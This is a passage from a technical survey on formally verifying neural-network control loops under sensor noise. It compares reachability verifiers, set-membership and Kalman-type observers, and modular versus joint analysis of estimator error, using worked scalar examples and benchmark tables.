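|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | no | 1 | 0.023 | 654,556 |
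| Reach-LP, the method above | yes | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | yes | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, a slower and tighter relaxation | yes | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | yes | 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP use the same network bounds and take about the same time. Almost all of the 400-fold difference between them comes from the link.

### The quadrotor experiment

The paper's test with sensor noise uses a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, takes measurements of all six as input. Each measurement has noise of up to ±0.001, and a disturbance of up to ±0.005 acts on each state equation. Reach-LP computed sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. The sets enclosed all the simulated positions and stayed small enough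 to be useful. Reach-SDP, the method it was compared with, does not guarantee that its sets cover the worst-case noise.

This is thin evidence about sensor noise. The paper plots the sets with and without uncertainty but doesn't print their sizes, and it switches the noise and the disturbance on together, so the comparison can't show how much of the growth comes from the sensor. The noise is also very small. If positions are in metres, ±0.001 is a millimetre, an error far smaller than that of the sensors most drones carry outdoors. The experiment shows that the computation works and is fast, but not how much realistic noise a verifier could handle before its sets became useless.

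### Fresh noise, bias and drift

The method allows the noise to take its worst value at every step, independently of earlier steps. Real sensor errors are often related from one step to the next. A badly mounted sensor may be wrong by the same amount all day, and a sensor's error may drift slowly as it warms up. A proof that covers independent worst-case noise also covers a bias or a drift within the same range, but the method may reject control loops that are safe when the error is only a bias or a drift.

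The verifier encodes a constant bias b by adding it to the state, with the equation b⁺ = b and a starting range, and giving the network Cx + b as input. For noise ν with a limited rate of change, it adds ν to the state with ν⁺ = ν + d, where d is a disturbance of at most D per step, and restricts ν to its allowed range after each step. Neither extra state is necessary if the engineer already knows roughly what the bias is, because an asymmetric noise range, say from 0.1 to 0.3, puts the known part at the centre of the box.

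The previous section gave the scalar loop's long-run limits on |x| under fresh and constant errors. The middle row adds noise that drifts slowly.

| Noise within ±0.2 | Limit for k = 0.5 | Limit for k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any value at every step | 0.333 | 1.267 |
| Changes by at most 0.05 per step | 0.333 | 0.354 |
| Constant | 0.333 | 0.224 |

For k = 0.5, a constant error is the worst case, so the encoding makes no difference. For k = 1.9, the encoding determines whether the loop passes. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.5, the largest possible |x| under a constant bias is 0.73, reached after the first step, and the plant never leaves the safe set.

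The extra state variable helps only if the verifier tracks how x and b depend on each other. A box over the pair (x, b) loses this dependence because it permits every x in its range together with every b. At each step the worst case can then use b = 0.2 for one x and b = −0.2 for another, so the calculation returns 1.267, the same result as when the noise can take a new value at every step. To encode a bias, the verifier therefore needs to use sets with slanted faces or carry b through the whole run as a symbol.

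### Why the sets grow

Some of the reachable set's growth over the horizon is real, because noise and disturbances act on the plant at every step. The rest comes from loose bounds, and feedback compounds it. If the bounds on the scalar controller were 0.05 too loose on each side, the radius would follow r⁺ = 0.7r + 0.43 and approach 1.43 instead of 1.27. With a neural network controller, the bounds also get looser as the set grows.

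Boxes add further overestimation when the dynamics rotate the set. A square turned by 45° needs an upright box √2 times as wide to contain it. If each new box must contain the previous box after it turns, then after eight turns the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that this wrapping error affects their verifier, CLIPPER, on the benchmarks with a turning vehicle, where it reports boxes and does worse than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes.

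One remedy is to bound several steps at once. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, a 2025 paper, uses the term one-shot reachability for the extreme case, in which a single computation covers the whole horizon. CLIPPER's version, called symbolic reachability, bounds the state at each step by linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves correlations between steps. If the disturbances were sensor noise, these bounds could easily distinguish fresh noise from a bias by using a new symbol at each step for the noise and the same symbol at every step for the bias.

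The other remedy is to split the starting set into pieces, compute the reachable sets of each piece and take their union. More neurons are exactly linear over a smaller piece, and the rest have tighter bounds. In the table above, using 16 pieces cut Reach-LP's error by a factor of 47 and took about 15 times the computation. Uniform grids waste computation, so Everett and colleagues also describe a guided version that simulates some trajectories and keeps splitting only the pieces whose computed sets extend beyond the simulated trajectories.

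*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) ran the pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Using eight pieces reduced the volume of the sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. At the longest horizons, five times those of the main tests, 42% of the quadrotor runs still ended with sets of infinite volume. Splitting on the three attitude angles lowered this to 24%.

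Fresh sensor noise limits the benefit of splitting the starting set. If |x| ≤ 0.5 in the scalar example is split into 16 pieces, each piece has a half-width of 0.031, but the controller's input still has a half-width of 0.231 because splitting doesn't reduce the noise. After one step, each piece has grown to a half-width of 0.40, compared with 0.73 for the unsplit set. Most of the benefit is gone after that step, and the same amount of noise is added again at the next.

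A verifier can also split the noise range, or split again at later steps. CLIPPER can split the state at any step, which on two benchmarks gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces. Splitting the noise range quickly becomes impractical. Six noisy readings over 12 steps are 72 separate variables, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁷² pieces.

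### What the newer verifiers accept

Papers since 2021 use "noise", "perturbation" and "uncertainty" for several different things, so readers have to check the equations to see which one is meant. If the network's input is the state x itself, the model assumes a perfect sensor, even if other parts of the model are uncertain.

CLIPPER unrolls the control loop over the horizon into one large graph and applies branch and bound to it, splitting either state variables or neurons' input ranges. Its ε is the disturbance described in the first section, and the controller reads the state x directly. On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks it split only states, because most of the slack in the bounds came from the plant dynamics. In the unicycle problem, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were undecided on the first pass. Sensor noise would probably increase the network's share of the slack, because wider inputs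 leave more neurons undecided.

One of CLIPPER's experiments comes close to sensor noise. In an emergency-braking problem, a generative network turns the distance to an obstacle into a camera image, and four hidden variables of at most 0.01 alter the image. CLIPPER lets these variables take new values at every control step, so they act like fresh noise on the distance reading, while the speed reading stays exact. An earlier study had left 3,868 cells of the state space undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but 1,105 of those can be settled with a simple argument about stopping distances, without analyzing the network.

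Forward-backward verifiers split the horizon instead. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes forward sets from the starting states and backward sets from the unsafe states. If the two don't meet, and no forward set touches the unsafe states, the loop is safe. The 50-step unicycle problem uses 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones, because each backward step takes more computation. The method also distinguishes states that may reach a set under some perturbation, which matter for unsafe sets, from states that must reach it under every perturbation, which matter for goals. Here too, the perturbation acts on the next state and the controller reads the true state x, as in the method's first outline, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Even the 2021 paper sets the noise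 to zero in its section on backward sets.

Shen and Chou mention sensing errors but model them only at the start of the run, by placing the true state in a box around the estimate. Afterwards, the controller receives the true state. In the scalar loop with k = 1.9, an error of 0.2 in the initial position alone leaves |x| ≤ 0.14 after one step and 0.098 after two, and the effect dies out. If every reading can have a new error of up to 0.2, |x| can grow to 1.27.

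| Verifier | What may be uncertain | Noise in the network's input |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, forward | start, disturbance, measurement | yes |
| Everett and colleagues, backward | none, for a given target set | no |
| Akinwande and colleagues, CLIPPER | start, disturbance | only image variations in the braking test |
| Akinwande and colleagues, FABRIC | start, disturbance | no |
| Shen and Chou | start | no |

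Two more papers follow the pattern. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls a term w noise, but w enters the plant, and the policy reads the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, repeatedly bounds the map f(x, π(x)), which has no noise input. Lin and colleagues do allow for errors in the estimate, but they use Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which a later section discusses.

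The obstacle seems to be how the problems are defined more than the mathematics. A tool that bounds arbitrary computation graphs could bound f(x, π(x + ν)) with ν as a second input, and FABRIC's optimisation problem would need one extra set of variables. An engineer can also get a sound answer from an unmodified tool by declaring a disturbance large enough to cover the noise. The effect of the noise on the plant is B(π(x + ν) − π(x)), which is never larger than Mγ|ν|, with M and γ as in the previous section, so a disturbance of that size is enough. For the scalar loop this gives 0.38 and adds no conservatism. For a network, γ is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, so the declared disturbance can be much larger than the real effect.

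### The limit: a network without memory

So far, the command has depended only on the current measurement, so the verifier has needed to track only the state x. That assumption excludes many ordinary machines. Suppose the sensor in the double integrator experiment reported only the position p and the controller were u = −kp. The closed-loop matrix would have determinant 1 + k/2, which exceeds 1 for every positive k, so the plant would not converge. A zero or negative k doesn't make it converge either. No gain works because damping the motion requires the speed, and inferring the speed takes at least two position readings.

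A filter or observer supplies that memory, and its internal variables become part of the loop. The method can still treat the estimator as a noisy sensor, with y = x̂ and the estimation error e in place of ν. This is sound if e stays within a known box at every step, but it lets the error jump from one side of the box to the other at every step, which is the worst case for a controller like k = 1.9. The box also has to be obtained some other way, since a sensor's data sheet bounds ν and not e.

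## How large can an estimator's error be?

When the plant and the observer are linear, a bound on the estimation error e follows from the bound on the sensor noise ν. If a disturbance w also acts on the plant, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, the error equation from the first section gains one term:

e⁺ = (A − LC)e + Lν − w

The command does not appear in the equation for the estimation error e, so as long as the observer's model is exact, a bound on e holds for any controller, including an unverified neural network.

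Let the noise stay in a set V and the disturbance in a set W. Each step then adds to the error some point of D = LV ⊕ (−W), where the Minkowski sum ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. If the error starts at zero, after n steps it can be anywhere in

D ⊕ (A − LC)D ⊕ … ⊕ (A − LC)ⁿ⁻¹D

and nowhere else. When A − LC is stable, the later terms shrink geometrically and the sum approaches a bounded set E∞. This set is invariant, and every other closed invariant set contains it, so no smaller error bound can hold at all times. An error that starts outside E∞ converges to it but may never quite enter, so a proof also has to carry the leftover (A − LC)ⁿe₀.

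In practice, a finite sum is enough. If D is convex and contains zero, and (A − LC)ˢD fits inside αD for some α < 1, then the sum of the first s terms, scaled by 1/(1 − α), is invariant and contains E∞.

For the scalar plant, E∞ is an interval. If the noise is at most μ and there is no disturbance, its half-width is

|L|μ / (1 − |1.2 − L|)

With μ = 0.2 and L = 0.7 this is 0.14/0.5 = 0.28, while a raw sensor reading is never wrong by more than 0.2. The observer's bound is larger partly because x̂⁺ is a prediction for the next step, made before the next reading arrives, and the plant multiplies any error by 1.2 in the meantime.

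### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

A set-membership observer does this calculation while the machine runs. It keeps a set S that is certain to contain the true state, rather than a single estimate, and uses each measurement to keep S small. At every step it maps S through a matrix and adds the set of possible disturbances, so it needs a type of set for which both operations take little computation.

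A box needs only two numbers per variable, but it has the same wrapping error that inflates reachable sets. This can make an observer's error bound useless, because the box can grow while the true error shrinks to zero. For example, if A − LC rotates the error by 45° and multiplies its size by 0.8 at every step, the box grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 per step.

An ellipsoid {x : (x − c)ᵀH⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1} takes as much memory as a Kalman filter's estimate and covariance, and an invertible matrix maps it exactly to another ellipsoid. But the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so the observer has to enclose the sum in a larger ellipsoid at every step. Althoff's *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021* dates ellipsoidal observers to the 1960s.

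A zonotope is a set of the form {c + Gξ}, where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. Each column of G, called a generator, defines a line segment, and the zonotope contains every point reached by starting at the centre c and adding one point from each segment. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) make a square, and adding (1, 1) makes a hexagon. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix M gives one with centre Mc and generators MG. To add two zonotopes, the observer adds their centres and combines their lists of generators. Both operations are exact. Combastel (2015), in *Zonotopes and Kalman observers*, chose zonotopes because these matrix calculations avoid handling the corners and faces of the equivalent polytope, which are often extremely numerous. A box in 20 dimensions, for example, has about a million corners but only 20 generators. But G gains columns at every step, so the observer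 regularly replaces the less important generators with a box that encloses them.

The calculation must also use the measurement. A reading with noise of at most σ confines the state to the strip |Cx − y| ≤ σ, and strip-based observers intersect the predicted set with this strip. In the scalar plant, if |x| ≤ 0.5 and u = 0, the predicted set is |x| ≤ 0.6. A reading of 0.5 with noise up to 0.2 puts x between 0.3 and 0.7, and combining this with the prediction leaves x between 0.3 and 0.6. The half-width of that interval is 0.15, which is less than the sensor's error bound of 0.2. An empty intersection would prove that the model or one of the assumed limits is wrong.

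The intersection of a zonotope with a strip is usually not a zonotope. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations that ξ must satisfy, represent the intersection exactly. However, the observer then has to solve a linear program to find the range of any single variable.

### The zonotopic Kalman filter

Combastel's filter avoids intersections by running the observer equation on sets. Althoff and Rath (2021), in *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, set out its equations. Suppose the state lies in the zonotope with centre c and generators G, and that the disturbance and the noise lie in zonotopes centred on zero with generators E and F. Since y − Cx − ν = 0, adding L times that expression to the plant equation changes nothing:

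x⁺ = (A − LC)x + Bu + Ly − Lν + w

Replacing x, ν and w with their sets gives the next zonotope:

c⁺ = Ac + Bu + L(y − Cc)

G⁺ = [(A − LC)G, LF, E]

The true state stays inside for any L, so the filter is free to choose the gain that keeps the set small. It minimises the F-radius, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries of G⁺. Writing P for GGᵀ, the squared F-radius is the trace of

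(A − LC)P(A − LC)ᵀ + LFFᵀLᵀ + EEᵀ

and the gain that minimises it is

L = APCᵀ(CPCᵀ + FFᵀ)⁻¹

These are the Kalman filter's equations, with FFᵀ in place of the noise covariance R and EEᵀ in place of Q. The extra factor A appears because this form combines the correction with the next prediction. Orihuela's *Comparison of the guaranteed state estimator and the zonotopic Kalman filter* compares the zonotopic filter with a strip-based estimator that also seeks to minimise the F-radius.

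The F-radius differs from the width of the set, because the half-width along an axis is the sum of the absolute values in one row of G, while the F-radius adds squares. In the scalar plant with F = 0.2 and no disturbance, the filter's gain settles at 0.367 and the guaranteed half-width at 0.44, whereas a fixed gain of 0.7 gives a half-width of 0.28. Surprisingly, merging all the generators into one after every step lowers the half-width to 0.27, because it changes P and the gain then settles at 0.77.

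Althoff and Rath compared 18 observers on a car model with six state variables during a double lane change at 15 m/s, with 10 ms per step. The scores below are root-mean-square half-widths relative to the tightest observer for each variable. Of the three variables scored, only side slip is not measured.

| Observer | Side slip | Yaw rate | Lateral position | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
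| Constrained zonotopes, strips | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.41 |
| Zonotopes, strips, smallest F-radius | 1.85 | 1.36 | 2.62 | 0.55 |
| Zonotopic Kalman filter | 2.02 | 32.35 | 3.61 | 0.47 |
| Interval observer | 2.67 | 37.26 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| Ellipsoids, strips | 3.21 | 292.8 | 94.33 | 1.09 |
| Ellipsoids, observer equation | 2.00 | 65.90 | 4.81 | 0.05 |

All six finish within the 10 ms, but constrained zonotopes need another 492 ms per step to compute the ranges of individual variables. The yaw-rate column probably makes the zonotopic Kalman filter look weaker than it is. Strip-based observers use the current step's reading, while this filter finishes its set before that reading arrives, so its sets are looser but ready in time for the controller. A strip-based observer would need an extra prediction to be ready in time, which would add about 0.1 ms and presumably widen its sets.

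These rankings don't carry over to nonlinear plants. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) tested 14 observers, several of which linearise the plant at each step and add a set that covers the linearisation error. On a mildly nonlinear oscillator, the zonotopic Kalman filter was the fastest at 1.64 ms per step, but the box around its set was 2.9 times as wide per side as that of the tightest observer, which used ellipsoids. On a strongly nonlinear version of the oscillator, these two observers and two others failed before the end of the run.

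On a chain of 30 water tanks, only three observers completed all 100 steps. Several of the others produced sets so large that they included negative water levels, where the model's square roots are undefined. The zonotopic Kalman filter was again the fastest over the first 40 steps, at 11.8 ms per step compared with 367 ms for the tightest observer, but it failed later. Constrained zonotopes also scale badly, even on linear plants. *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters With Respect to Initial Conditions* (2022) reports that a standard filter of this type took 74 ms per step with 10 state variables and 601 ms with 30.

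### The best gain on average and in the worst case

An ordinary Kalman filter for the scalar plant arrives at the same gain of 0.367. Without process noise, its prediction variance settles where the growth in one step cancels the effect of one correction:

P⁻ = 1.44 · P⁻R/(P⁻ + R), so P⁻ = 0.44R

If the sensor noise has standard deviation 0.1, its variance R is 0.01, the error variance P⁻ is 0.0044, and the error's standard deviation is 0.066. The gain is 1.2 × 0.44/1.44 = 0.367. Any other fixed gain L gives a larger standard deviation, equal to 0.1L/√(1 − (1.2 − L)²).

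| Error of the scalar observer | L = 0.367 | L = 0.7 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation, independent noise of deviation 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| Deviation, same noise with correlation 0.9 between steps | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Root mean square, independent noise plus a constant bias of 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Worst case, noise of at most 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The gain that is best on average, L = 0.367, has the largest worst-case error of the three. With this gain, the observer keeps five sixths of its old error at every step, which helps when the noise in successive readings cancels but lets the noise accumulate when it doesn't. With L = 1.2, the observer keeps none of its old error, because it only multiplies the last reading by 1.2 and adds the command. For all three gains, the worst noise sequence is a constant error of 0.2.

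The top and bottom rows can describe the same sensor. For example, noise that equals 0.2 or −0.2 with probability 1/8 each, and is otherwise zero, has a standard deviation of 0.1. Five readings in a row with noise of 0.2 take the Kalman filter's error from zero to 0.26, which is more than the observer with L = 1.2 can reach. At 100 readings per second, such a run happens about once every six minutes.

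The controller with k = 0.5 keeps the safe set invariant for errors up to 0.6, so any of the three observers is accurate enough. The controller with k = 1.9 tolerates errors only up to 0.158, which is smaller than all of the worst-case bounds.

### When the covariance is wrong

A linear Kalman filter's P does not depend on the measurements, so it stays the same when the model's assumptions fail. If the sensor in the scalar example actually has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error's standard deviation doubles to 0.133, but the value computed from P⁻ is still 0.066.

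Leaving out process noise can be worse. Suppose the filter's model assumes a constant state. After 10,000 readings, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, P implies an error of about 0.001, and the filter corrects its estimate by a ten-thousandth of the difference between each new reading and its prediction. The estimate is then the average of all past readings, so if the state has drifted by 0.0001 per step, the estimate lags behind by 0.5.

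Bias and correlated noise break the assumption that errors in successive readings average out. The table's middle rows show the effects. With a correlation of 0.9, the deviation for the Kalman gain is 2.6 times what P⁻ implies, and the three gains rank as they do in the worst case. With both a bias and random noise, the middle gain does best. For this mixed case, Noack, Pfaff and Hanebeck, in *Optimal Kalman Gains for Combined Stochastic and Set-Membership State Estimation*, derive a gain that minimises the mean squared error when some errors are random and others are only bounded.

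Outliers are a problem because the correction is proportional to the difference between the reading and its predicted value, however implausible that difference is. One reading that is off by 5 shifts the scalar estimate by 1.8 without changing P, and the error then takes another 16 steps to fall below 0.1.

Engineers look for such failures with consistency tests. A common one takes the surprise s = y − Cx̂⁻ at each step and computes

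q = sᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹s

If the model is right, the expected value of q is the number of sensor readings per step. With one Gaussian sensor and 100 steps, the average of q should fall between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of runs. A higher average means the filter is overconfident. In the scalar example, a true noise deviation of 0.2 gives an average of 4, which is easy to detect. A true deviation of 0.11 gives 1.21, which is too close to 1 to detect reliably in 100 steps. In simulation, where the true state is known, engineers can test eᵀP⁻¹e in the same way; its average should be the number of state variables.

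The correlated noise in the table would pass the test on the size of q, because q still averages exactly 1 even though the error's variance is seven times what P⁻ implies. But each surprise here has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, whereas the surprises in a correct filter are uncorrelated, so a separate test for correlation detects the problem.

No such test can detect some biases, such as that of a position sensor mounted 10 cm off centre. A bias of 0.1 in the scalar plant does raise the average of q to 2, because the plant's instability keeps the wrong estimate from matching the readings. But if the plant multiplied x by 1 instead of 1.2, the estimate would settle at the biased value and the surprises would average zero. P is therefore not an error bound, even if the estimator passes every test. Conformal methods, which a later section covers, instead use recorded errors to calibrate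 a bound.

### Linearisation and the extended Kalman filter

The extended Kalman filter applies the Kalman equations to a nonlinear plant, replacing A and C at each step with the derivatives of f and h at the current estimate. Its covariance ignores whatever the derivatives miss, which is roughly proportional to the square of the error. A simplified model shows what this does. Suppose that

|e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + e² + m

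where m bounds the noise's contribution. With m = 0.04, the right side is smaller than |e| as long as |e| lies between 0.1 and 0.4. An error that starts below 0.4 shrinks towards 0.1 and stays bounded, while one that starts above 0.4 may grow without limit. If m exceeds 0.0625, no such range exists, and even a perfect initial estimate guarantees nothing.

Published theorems have the same structure: the initial error and the noise must both be small. Many of them prove that the error is exponentially bounded in mean square, which means that

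E|eₙ|² ≤ a·|e₀|²·ϑⁿ + b

for some positive a and b and some ϑ between 0 and 1. The effect of the initial error dies out and a fixed level b remains. *An Exponentially stable Extended Kalman Filter with Estimate dependent Process noise Covariance* (2026) uses this definition for a filter on chemical reaction networks, with a conservative limit in its stability condition.

*Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) assumes that the linearised plant is uniformly detectable, which means roughly that any motion the sensors miss dies out by itself. This keeps P between two positive multiples of the identity matrix. If the initial error and both kinds of noise are also small enough, the paper gives a bound on the largest error that holds with any chosen probability.

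The plant affects how quickly a filter's initial error fades. *Convergence of the extended Kalman filter with small and state-dependent noise* (2025) proves that the effect of this error decays exponentially when the noise is small and certain technical conditions hold. For the continuous-time version of the filter, *On the Stability and the Exponential Concentration of Extended Kalman-Bucy filters* (2016) requires the plant to be stable enough. Otherwise, a filter with a wrong initial estimate may be too sensitive to small perturbations of the sensor.

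The small-initial-error condition matters because a filter that starts too far from the true state may never converge to it. Suppose the state is constant at x = 1, the sensor reports x² and the filter starts at x̂ = −1. The predicted measurement is correct, so the surprise is only noise. The derivative of x² at the estimate is −2, so the linearised plant looks observable and P shrinks with every reading. Yet the estimate remains wrong by 2, and tests on the surprises cannot detect the error.

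The main difficulty in verification is putting a number on "small enough" for a particular plant. A set-membership observer that covers the linearisation error avoids this problem, because its set either stays small or visibly diverges.

### Neural observers with proved error decay

A network can also replace the gain L. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, start with linear plants whose matrices are known and use the observer

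dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + π(y − Cx̂)

where the network π has a linear shortcut from input to output, which does the work of L, alongside its layers of neurons.

The error decays if there is a positive definite matrix P for which V(e) = eᵀPe always decreases. The graph of a ReLU or tanh lies between two straight lines through the origin, which gives a quadratic inequality between each neuron's input and output. Adding these inequalities, with nonnegative multipliers, to the derivative of V leaves a single matrix condition, called a linear matrix inequality. If a solver finds a P that satisfies it, the error decays exponentially from any starting value. Under additional limits on the network's weights, a solution exists exactly when the plant is observable.

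The method also covers two classes of uncertain plant. One is a chain of integrators, such as position, speed and acceleration, whose highest derivative contains an unknown function. The other is a linear plant with an unknown term that enters through a known matrix. For both, the observer estimates the unknown term as an extra state variable. The proofs require that this term and its rate of change stay bounded and that the control keeps the state bounded. For the linear plant, the measurements must also determine both the state and the unknown term. The network receives the surprise divided by a small number ε. If M bounds how fast the unknown term changes, then for the linear plant the long-run error is at most a constant times ε²M in the state and a constant times εM in the unknown term.

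All the theorems assume a perfect sensor, y = Cx. Noise appears only in a simulation of the X-29 aircraft, where observers with nine hidden neurons tracked the state well, as did a Kalman filter. A network that violated the matrix condition also tracked it well, which suggests that the condition is conservative.

The same Lyapunov argument also works for bounded noise. If the noise is at most μ and the network's Lipschitz constant is γ, noise can change the network's output by up to γμ/ε, because the estimator divides the surprise by ε. The bound on the state error is then a constant times (ε²M + γμ), and the bound on the unknown term's error is a constant times (εM + γμ/ε). A small ε therefore gives a poor estimate of the disturbance when the sensor is noisy, as in a high-gain observer. This matters most for controllers that subtract the estimated disturbance from their command.

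Solving the matrix inequality is practical only for tiny networks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* that a direct solver succeeded with 9 hidden neurons, found no solution with 128 and failed with 576. They consider linear plants with an unknown term, again with y = Cx, and train the observer in two stages. The first stage samples many error values and penalises the network wherever V does not decrease fast enough. The second stage adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is negative, which makes the inequality hold.

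| Training of the 576-neuron observer, X-29 | Time (s) | Root-mean-square error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled errors only | 99.5 | 1.03 |
| Matrix inequality only | 2,210 | 0.27 |
| Both stages | 895 | 0.22 |

Only the second stage produces the certificate. Wang and colleagues also prove that, with enough successful samples, the neighbourhoods in which V decreases will almost certainly cover the whole region of interest. This gives little practical assurance, because the X-29 observer has eight error variables, and covering an eight-dimensional cube of side 1 with balls of radius 0.05 takes at least six billion balls. The sampled condition also cannot hold near zero error, because its penalty for the changing disturbance is proportional to the error, while the terms that could offset it shrink with the square of the error. The certificate can therefore support only decay to a neighbourhood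 of zero, as in Chen and colleagues' bound.

In simulations of a quadrotor landing in the air cushion near the ground, adding the trained observer to a standard controller cut the tracking error from 2.20 m to 0.15 m, compared with 0.57 m for a network trained to predict the ground effect. In simulations of an underwater vehicle crossing a vortex street, the error was 0.050 m with the trained observer and 0.096 m with a conventional disturbance observer.

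The evidence for robustness to a wrong model is less convincing. When Wang and colleagues perturbed the X-29's A and C matrices by half their size, the 576-neuron observer kept the aircraft within limits in 56 of 100 trials, compared with 49 for a linear observer. That gap is about one standard error if the trials are independent. The 576-neuron observer's average tracking error was much smaller, 0.012 m against 0.205 m, but that average covers only the successful trials. The certificate doesn't cover these perturbations, because it assumes the nominal matrices. Wang and colleagues list model mismatch and severe noise among the conditions that can make it less useful.

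## How is a loop verified with the estimator inside it?

To prove a loop safe, the verifier has to combine a bound on the estimation error e with the plant and the controller, and there are two ways to do so. In the modular route, the verifier finds a set that always contains e, then verifies the controller as if e were sensor noise that could take any value in that set at every step. In the joint route, it treats the plant and the estimator as one system with state (x, x̂), whose only outside input is the real sensor noise ν.

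The two routes can disagree about the same loop. Take the scalar plant with the observer gain L = 0.7 and noise of at most 0.2:

x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x − ke

e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.7ν

Both x and e start at zero. The modular route needs only the error bound of 0.28 from the previous section. With k = 1.9, it gives |x| ≤ 1.9 × 0.28/0.3 = 1.773. This bound is above the limit of 1, so the modular route cannot verify the loop.

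The joint route follows the noise itself. Suppose one reading has ν = 1 and all the others are exact. The error becomes 0.7, then 0.35, then 0.175, and from the second step on it moves x to

−1.33, 0.27, −0.52, 0.20, −0.22, 0.11, …

This sequence is the impulse response from ν to x. Because the loop is linear, x at any moment is the sum of such responses to all past readings, each scaled by that reading's noise. The worst noise sequence gives every term the same sign, so |x| can approach 0.2 times the sum of the absolute values. For k = 1.9 the m-th entry is −1.33 × (0.5ᵐ − (−0.7)ᵐ)/1.2. The absolute values add up to 2.956, so the bound is 0.591 and the loop passes.

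The modular bound is three times as large because in its worst case the error jumps between 0.28 and −0.28 at every step. This observer cannot produce such an error, because from e = 0.28 the next error is 0.14 + 0.7ν, which lies between 0 and 0.28. The most harmful noise alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, and the observer damps it to an error of ±0.093. With k = 0.5, however, the worst error is constant, and constant noise can produce it, so the modular route adds no conservatism.

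| Limit on the size of x, starting from zero | k = 0.5 | k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No observer, controller reads y | 0.333 | 1.267 |
| Observer, modular route | 0.467 | 1.773 |
| Observer, joint route | 0.467 | 0.591 |

The observer therefore keeps the aggressive controller from failing but makes the gentle one's worst case slightly worse. In a modular proof, the observer would have appeared to make both controllers worse.

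The joint analysis also covers other starting points. With k = 1.9, every start with |x| ≤ 1 is safe if the initial error is at most 0.158. The true-state analysis gave the same figure as the largest tolerable error, but that limit had to hold at every step rather than only at the first.

A wrong model is another reason to keep the estimator in the proof. If the actuator is 10% weaker than the observer assumes, the command no longer cancels out of the error equation, so no error bound holds independently of the controller. The joint calculation uses the mismatched equations directly and gives 0.755 for k = 1.9, which is still safe.

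All this depends on tracking how x and e vary together. A box around the joint state allows every combination of x and e in their ranges, so the result is 1.773 again.

The modular approach is still the usual one. Lin and colleagues first model the sensor, estimator and controller as one closed loop, but for computation they replace the estimator with x̂ = x + e, where e can take any value within fixed bounds. They note that wide enough bounds can cover any estimator but make the analysis more conservative. The modular approach also keeps the state at its original dimension, and a linear observer's error bound remains valid after the controller is retrained. For a network that reads camera images, there may be no equation for e that a joint analysis could use.

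### Separate and combined error sets in predictive control

Designers of model predictive controllers encountered the same conservatism. At each step, such a controller uses a plant model to plan a sequence of commands, then applies only the first. To allow for noise, it plans for a noise-free state x̄ and keeps x̄ far enough inside the limits to cover any deviation of the true state from it.

Ji, Geng and Driggs-Campbell (2020), in *Robust Output Feedback MPC with Reduced Conservatism under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty*, describe how early designs bounded that deviation. They computed one set for the estimation error and another for the gap between the estimate and the plan, and added them. In the scalar example with x̄ = 0, the gap is x̂ itself, which follows

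x̂⁺ = (1.2 − k)x̂ + 0.7(ν − e)

This limits |x̂| to 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.28)/0.3 = 1.12, and adding the error bound of 0.28 gives |x| ≤ 1.40 for both controllers. Even the gentle controller fails, although its state can never exceed 0.467. This happens because a noisy reading changes x̂ and e by the same amount without moving the plant, but the sets for x̂ and e both include that change, so adding their bounds counts it twice.

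Bounding both errors with a single set removes the double counting. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, compute an invariant set for the pair of errors, in twice as many dimensions as the plant's state. They compute it before the controller runs, so the optimisation at each step is no harder than with a known state. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) notes that one combined Lyapunov function or invariant set is less conservative than two separate ones.

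Ji and colleagues' own method bounds x − x̄ directly, using ellipsoids that scale better to large plants. But it lets e take any value in its ellipsoid at each step, so on the scalar loop it would reproduce the modular results, 0.467 and 1.773.

### What the joint state costs

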